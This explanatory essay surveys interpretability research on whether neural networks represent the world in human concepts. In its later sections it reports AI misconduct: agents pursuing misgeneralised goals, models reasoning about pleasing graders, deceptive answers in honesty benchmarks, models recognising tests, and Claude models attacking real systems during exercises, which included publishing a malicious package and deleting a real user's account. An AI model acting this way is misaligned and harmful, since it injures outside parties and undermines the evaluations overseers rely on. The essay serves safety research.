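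That seems too generous. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on the synthetic games those models chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time. Two models that read the same moves could also have similar states because both record the moves. The high accuracy across seven models shows that more than one architecture can learn the task, but Nanda and colleagues' method is better for finding out which variables a network uses.

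### Whether the network learns new tasks in terms of the board

A network could use the board to predict moves and still ignore it when learning something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with what they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples of a new task are always compatible with many general rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of these rules over others. The researchers gave the network new tasks and examined how it extended them to unfamiliar cases, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's internal states.

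For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network a little further on a small number of games labelled this way, then recorded the labels it gave other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the network learns in terms of boards, two games that reach the same board should get the same label every time, even if the moves came in different orders. Games that reach different boards should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues scored the two tests separately because a network that gave every game the same label would get a perfect score on the same-board test.

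Researchers compared networks that had already learned to predict moves with networks that started the labelling tasks untrained. For the transformer, learning to predict moves barely changed the same-board score, which was 0.71 without this training and 0.70 with it (1 is perfect). The different-board score fell from 0.84 without the training to 0.62 with it. The training improved the same-board scores of four other kinds of network, but they stayed well below 1.

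The choice between labelling discs by colour and by owner can't explain these scores. The probe only tests whether two games have reached the same board. Unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs determines whose turn it is, so two boards that match in colours also match in owners.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the output often had some discs wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. These results are compatible with the experiments on Othello-GPT, since a network may compute the board when predicting moves and rely on something else when it learns a new task. A designer who finds the board with a probe therefore can't assume that the network will use it in new tasks. Networks that scored higher on the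 inductive bias probe were also better at learning tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour had more discs.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

The same researchers ran a more striking version of the test with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived those paths from a force between the planet and the sun,

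F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's variables also apply to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would come to use them.

In one study, researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and compared the network with an "oracle", a model given these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different physical states, and different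 answers for systems in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues next trained the network to predict the force itself. When they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions, but from the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. They conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb rather than a single law.

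However, the test of the force's strength was harder for the network than for the oracle, because the oracle received the masses while the network had only positions. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The network therefore had little basis for working out the force in an unfamiliar system, whichever variables it used. The missing masses can't fully explain its errors, because the predicted force should still have pointed towards the sun and weakened with distance, and the predictions for our own solar system were also wrong.

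### What appeared when the training changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what in the training had kept Newton's variables from appearing. They first looked at how Vafa and colleagues had represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network treated every interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than two distant ones, so the network had to learn which places were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network could hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

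Liu and colleagues found that fewer intervals gave a much better map. Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoided the problem, but small errors then grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off, because the network predicts an orbit one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in. To prevent this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. The network then predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with intervals.

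Newton's force still didn't appear clearly until they made a third change, which was to limit how far back the network could look. If Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict the next one. A network that sees a hundred positions can work out the whole ellipse and continue along it.

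Linear probes found just this difference:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw more points predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented Newton's force less well.

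Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem by using one planet per orbit and giving every sun the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. It is also unclear how meaningful the lower scores of 0.9 are. Garg's argument applies here too, since a linear probe might achieve much of that score from the coordinates alone.

### Different variables and missing ones

When a probe fails, the network may represent the same facts in different variables. In Othello-GPT, a disc's owner and the turn together determine its colour, so the researchers only had to probe for the owner instead of the colour. The network may also predict correctly without the designer's variable because the task doesn't require it. For example, it can find the next point on an ellipse without calculating a force. Probing for different variables won't help a designer who needs that force, and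 Liu and colleagues had to change the training to get it.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that both problems are common in deep learning. He thinks networks often capture real patterns in Dennett's sense, but their representations tend not to match the natural variables of what they model, and their competence is often spread over fragments that each work only locally. Vafa and colleagues' five formulas would be an example of such fragments, unless the missing masses explain them.

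Whether a variable seems to be missing can also depend on the probe. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the planet's position determines its acceleration, so a flexible enough non-linear probe would find the acceleration even in the network that continues ellipses, by doing Newton's calculation itself. Nanda and colleagues raise a related puzzle about a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the quantity used in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural variable may depend on the observer.

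An intervention would help settle such cases, as it did for Othello. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so their results don't establish that the network with the short view uses the force it represents. In their units, a planet at distance 1 from the sun has an acceleration of 1, and the observations are 0.2 time units apart. If the network uses the force, doubling it in the network's internal state should move the predicted next position about 0.04 closer to the sun.

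## Whether networks and people arrive at the same concepts

Othello-GPT and the orbit networks each learned one small, artificial world, and the variables they used depended on what the task required. A network trained on millions of photographs, or on much of the written web, has far more to account for. Perhaps fewer sets of variables work as the demands grow, until every capable network uses the same ones, and people use them too. If so, designers could expect their descriptions to match a system's representation without checking each system.

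### The claim that capable networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, goals and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of one event. Huh and colleagues think a network trained on enough photographs or enough captions will recover the statistics of the events themselves.

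The researchers compare networks by which inputs each one treats as similar. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and an input's nearest neighbours are the inputs whose lists are closest to its own. For each input, the researchers find the k nearest neighbours in each of two networks, count how many neighbours the networks share, and divide by k. They then average the results over all the inputs. To compare a vision network with a language model, they gave the vision network pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the pictures' captions.

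Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more of a set of standard tasks were also more like one another. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, and the models that matched more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, this means that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, while unrelated networks would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score falls short of 1 because of noise or because the networks represent things differently.

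"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from each finding a different complicated one.

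They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world of separate events. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs that don't. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose snow appears in 10 per cent of moments, sledges in 2 per cent, and both in 1 per cent. The ratio is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 5. If a camera produces a different image for every event, and a writer uses a different word for every event, then the images and the words have the same ratio. A vision network and a language model would therefore end up with the same similarities.

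Real captions don't meet this condition. They leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues, who take that example from a reviewer, expect the agreement between two networks to be limited by the information their inputs share, much as only a natural latent is sure to be recoverable from another model. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision networks.

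Two networks could get a perfect score and still draw different distinctions. In the room with two thermometers, suppose the designer's model stores the temperatures w and d, while the system stores (w + d)/√2 and (w − d)/√2, which are the average and the difference, rescaled. Any two states of the room are as far apart in one model as in the other, so every state has the same neighbours in both. But opening the door changes one variable in the designer's model and two in the system's.

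### Similarity that comes from size

Larger networks may also look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is width, the number of values in each list. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in one network with all those in the other. If the lists are long and the inputs few, some values in one network will line up with values in the other by accident. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. In the networks they tested, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8.

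The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best score that arises by chance tends to rise with the number of pairs.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one. Any similarity that survives must be accidental. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search for the best pair of layers as before, and record the score. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

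(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. If a wider pair of networks also scores 0.40 but has a threshold of 0.38, its corrected score is only about 0.03.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 pictures with captions, and calculated how closely each measure of similarity followed the capability of the language model:

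| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after one set of points is rotated onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but that networks increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours. The distances between those neighbours differ from network to network. Networks that processed video gave similar results. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

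The correction weakens the original paper less than the new name suggests. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a nearest-neighbour measure, whose results barely changed, because the chance score for neighbours depends on k and n, not on the width of the network. The correction does remove most of the support for the stronger idea that networks are coming to share one overall map. Gröger and colleagues consider their hypothesis a refinement, since two networks with the same map would also have the same neighbours.

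### What the networks agree about

Two networks can agree about neighbours because both have learned something about the world or because both have learned the same quirk of their training data. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a vision network that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network misclassify it 45 per cent of the time. A second network trained on similar photographs might well group woks with noodles too, and their agreement would then reflect how food is photographed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says the models and their capacity probably cannot fully explain the convergence, because what a network represents also depends on the data.

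The same difficulty affects comparisons with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains shared the Platonic representation, larger and more broadly trained models should resemble brains more closely. Huh and colleagues cite studies that find substantial resemblance, and one in which the training data strongly affected it. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human performance, which could push networks towards human categories even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

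Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection, taken from Fodor. A state that is active for dogs, and for horses in poor light, might mean "dog" or "dog or dimly lit horse". If a second network groups the same pictures together, the two networks will agree perfectly under either reading. Landau and Keren think that settling what the state means requires finding out what later parts of the network do with it, and how this helps the network succeed at a task.

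They present the shuffling result as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but the two are different. Shuffling detects similarities that arise by accident. The link between the state and dimly lit horses is real, so a corrected score would still include it.

### Whether single neurons stand for human concepts

Scores for whole layers give little information about individual variables, so other researchers examine a network's neurons one at a time. Some neurons respond to things people have a word for. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reports a neuron in the vision system CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had earlier found a human brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name.

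In 2022, however, Anthropic's researchers wrote on their Transformer Circuits Thread that networks often appear to use a single neuron to represent many unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. If the first and second fire together, that might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread".

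If that is right, researchers need to separate the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this by rewriting each internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The analyst, not the network under study, determines the dictionary's size and how strongly to penalise using many features at once. By 2025 this reliance on the analyst's choices had become a serious worry. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to the label.

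*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which the features an autoencoder found depended heavily on assumptions built into its training. Some features correlated with a recognisable property of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The choice of method can also change the number of variables in a concept. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast page *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a method that finds a "rabbit" feature with several dimensions, in which the ears and the face are in different places.

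In 2026 several researchers went back to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's activity as autoencoder features do. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to spread the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now argued that researchers had misread the evidence for it.

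Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. In 2020, he and his colleagues described it as a mixture because it responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

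He has also started to count such neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. These treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

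The V-shape neuron looked disordered because the researchers' descriptions didn't match what it represented. They had described the pictures with nouns, and no noun covers both a cat and a car. But the percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. Another of Cammarata's neurons responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He treats this as one meaning that grew a branch. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him.

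Thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't compare like with like. The 70 per cent for GPT-2 XL at least concerns the same model, and with a sample of 500, the sampling error is only about 4 points either way. The larger uncertainty is in the judging. Someone who looks long enough at any set of pictures can probably find a phrase that covers them, so a phrase is convincing only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new pictures. "V shape" does fairly well on this test, because it explains why the neuron fires for a fox's face but not for a Dobermann's. Nanda also worries that such descriptions are incomplete, because knowing a neuron's main function doesn't reveal what it contributes in combination with others.

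### Distinctions that no human concept fits

Cammarata found a phrase for most of the neurons he examined, including one that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought a bargain that works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for that feeling, but a sentence can explain it. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a language model might also use distinctions that no explanation in human concepts could capture, however long. They call these xeno-representations. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, remarked that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Xeno-representations are different because researchers could observe them but couldn't say what they meant.

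The paper supports the possibility with a counting argument. It defines a property as any set of a network's possible internal states, so a network with N possible states has 2^N properties. If the set of states is infinite, as it is in the usual mathematical idealisation, then by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many properties. But people communicate in finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of those, so some properties must have no finite description.

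Real networks have finitely many states, so every property could in principle be written out as a list of the states that have it, but most of these lists would be too long to be practical. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and so 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 10^148 strings of 100 characters, so almost none of these properties has a description that short.

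This shows nothing about what a trained network represents, because a network doesn't use most of the properties its states have. The same argument applies to the control on an electric blanket. The blanket's temperature can vary continuously, so there are uncountably many sets of temperatures, but the switch depends only on whether the temperature is above or below the setting. Pierucci and colleagues accept this point. They describe most properties as arbitrary cuts through the space of states and leave it to experiments to find out which ones a model uses.

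The infinite version of the argument is even weaker. A real network's design and stored weights are a finite description of any distinction it computes, so a xeno-representation can't be one of the properties that have no finite description. Its description would have to be too long or too strange for anyone to understand.

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument, which is that researchers' search methods favour concepts people already have. A probe needs labelled examples, and many other methods also start from a property that somebody has named, such as refusal or deception. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it by the features that people can label afterwards. A long record of finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence about how many unfamiliar ones there are. Pierucci and colleagues still expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language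 models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Convergence between networks wouldn't show that they share our concepts, since two networks could converge on a distinction that no person has a concept for.

The paper proposes looking for a structure before asking what it means. A candidate structure must pass three tests. Researchers must be able to find it again across different prompts and sets of data. Changing it must have specific and repeatable effects on the model, larger than the effects of equally strong changes in random directions. And attempts to label it must produce weak or inconsistent labels while the structure stays the same. The effect need not make sense to anyone. In one hypothetical example, changing the structure makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". To guard against chance findings, researchers should use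 one set of data to choose the structure and the effect, and another to test them.

Researchers can also describe where a structure lies in relation to others. One example in the paper is the Principal Odor Map, in which a network places molecules that smell alike close together. People have few words for smells, but the map also predicts how distantly related animals respond to them. The paper's hypothetical example for language models is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late branch in a program that alters its result. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using something more exact.

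The first two tests are sound and worth running on familiar concepts too. The third can show only that nobody has found a good label yet. For years, InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars had a stable pattern of responses but no satisfactory description. Head Topics reports that Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours before he noticed the V shape, and that noticing it took him about five seconds. Othello-GPT's board seemed to have an awkward, non-linear form until someone thought of the labels "mine" and "yours". A candidate that fits no label tried so far may likewise have an ordinary one that nobody has thought of, and Pierucci and colleagues allow for this.

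### Putting internal states into words

Other researchers try to get a description from a model directly. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate a model's states into English and back, and lost 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in those states. The lost variation may include distinctions for which people have no concept, but it may also include noise or detail that a longer passage would have captured, and the measured loss doesn't separate these.

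The Jacobian lens, which Pierucci and colleagues attribute to Gurnee and colleagues, identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If a small push in some direction raises the chance that the model will later write "rabbit", the lens associates that direction with "rabbit". Gurnee and colleagues call the states that can influence the model's words in this way J-space, which makes up only part of the model's activity. The lens can therefore find a concept that has not yet appeared in the model's output. It can't show a distinction that has no word, because its only output is words.

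A third approach is to add a concept to a model's activity and test whether the model can identify it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activity in response to a word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might plant a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had added nothing.

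The model had no other clue to which word Lindsey had chosen, so its correct answers must have depended on the altered state. That is better evidence than an ordinary self-description, which a model could produce by imitating how people talk about their thoughts. But Lindsey made each pattern from an English word and counted an answer as correct if it named that word, so the experiment tests only whether a model can report concepts that people already have. If a model had to describe in English a distinction that people lack, it would presumably give the nearest word.

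A network's reports can also be correct every time without matching its internal representation. Suppose researchers trained Othello-GPT to report whether each disc is black or white. It could work out every colour from its representation of discs as "mine" and "yours", and anyone who read the answers would wrongly conclude that it represents discs by colour. Only an intervention on its internal states would reveal the mistake.

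## Tests that assume the system sees the situation the tester describes

To find out how an AI system will behave, testers often write a scenario, run the system in it and label the result. In one well-known test, a language model plays a trading program that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If the model makes the trade anyway and then denies having had inside information, the tester records that it deceived its manager. That label is correct only if the model represented a manager who could be misled, rather than a story it had been asked to continue.

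### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, and an observer would have said that it was trying to get the coin. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

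A score can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's behaviour fit both "it wants to go right" and "it wants to reach the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The part that chooses actions simply moved the agent right. It was therefore a mistake to assume that the agent had a single goal.

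Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from a policy that was pursuing no goal. McGregor and colleagues proved that every policy is optimal for some goal, so optimality can't distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues instead compare two probabilities for a path τ. They average p_agt(τ) over agents that each pursue a goal on a list, and p_dev(τ) over policies that pursue nothing. If reward is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average, the goal has misgeneralised. On a small grid where each listed goal was to reach a particular square, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and then got stuck. The researchers still have to write the list of goals, which they acknowledge is hard outside such small worlds.

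Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the original problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. To use this remedy, a designer must first notice that two descriptions coincide.

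In newer language models, the alternative description that fits the same behaviour often involves the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to please the developers. More varied training separated the two descriptions in the coin example, but it may not do so here, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well in every new situation. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training, reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The paper also cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal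 signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### What the label "deceptive" assumes

Several groups have tried to build deception detectors, such as probes that detect dishonesty from a model's internal states. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such examples.

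They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Calling a model strategically deceptive therefore attributes both beliefs and a goal to it. They adopt Dennett's account of belief, and add that an observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. Food, safety and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's desires, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so it takes no other action that could contradict its words.

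Some proposed test cases fail because habit would explain the behaviour just as well. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have deceived its owner on purpose, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned this, or may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

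Other cases may be role play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and must answer the President's question about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't establish what the model represented while it was playing the agent.

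A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept saying so under questioning. A tester who assumed that it still represented itself as Gemini would call this a lie. But when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped pretending as soon as someone told it to. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief. The contrast supports this, though persistence under questioning is weak evidence by itself, since a committed liar would persist too.

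Testers could try to avoid these problems by looking for any statement that the model believes is false, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could also label as deceptive only those cases where the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A detector tested on such cases might recognise only deception that the model puts into words.

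The paper recommends running further experiments to rule out role play, studying how context changes a model's beliefs, and working with agents whose actions can contradict what they say. It also suggests games in which lying helps a player to win. If two players lie equally well and only one has the detector, a working detector should let that player win more than half the time. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual lies. Existing detectors may still work on strategic deception, but researchers can't yet tell.

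### When a model suspects a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, the tester's scenario may be the least important part of what it represents. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures this recognition by grading what models write. It counts even a hedged remark that a request might be a test, but misses any recognition that the model doesn't mention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from both tests and real use to measure how reliably leading models recognise evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. The transcripts from real use are necessary because a model that called every transcript a test would identify all the tests correctly.

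*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises recent findings that models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and that larger models are better at it. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Recognising a test could badly distort its result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary situations, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tester will observe misbehaviour in only 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of runs. This calculation assumes that recognition changes behaviour, but the summary cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test, acting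 on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A mention of a test in a transcript is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to discard the result.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. A model that believes it is in a simulation may conclude that its actions cannot hurt anyone.

### Told one thing and shown another

In 2026, several Claude models acted on real computer systems during exercises that their instructions described as simulated. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and a fourth later. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, examines the first three in depth. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece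 of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

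In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. In September, the company withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. Those statements matched the testers' false description.

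Anthropic then compared what the models had been told with the evidence they had seen. It showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

This gap overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and they were answering a direct question while Mythos 5 was working on something else. A careful reader would give the instruction some weight. Suppose it makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds are 243 to 99 in favour of the real internet. The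 signs may not be independent, since a good replica would imitate many of them at once. Even so, the instruction doesn't excuse Mythos 5 for explaining away such signs for more than a thousand steps without a systematic check.

More informative evidence came from editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from there:

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What Anthropic added | What happened |
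|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Simulated | Signs of a real system | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | A real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It backed off in every run, up from 5.5% |
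| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record of a long-established business | It acted in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice forbidding access | It acted in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data |

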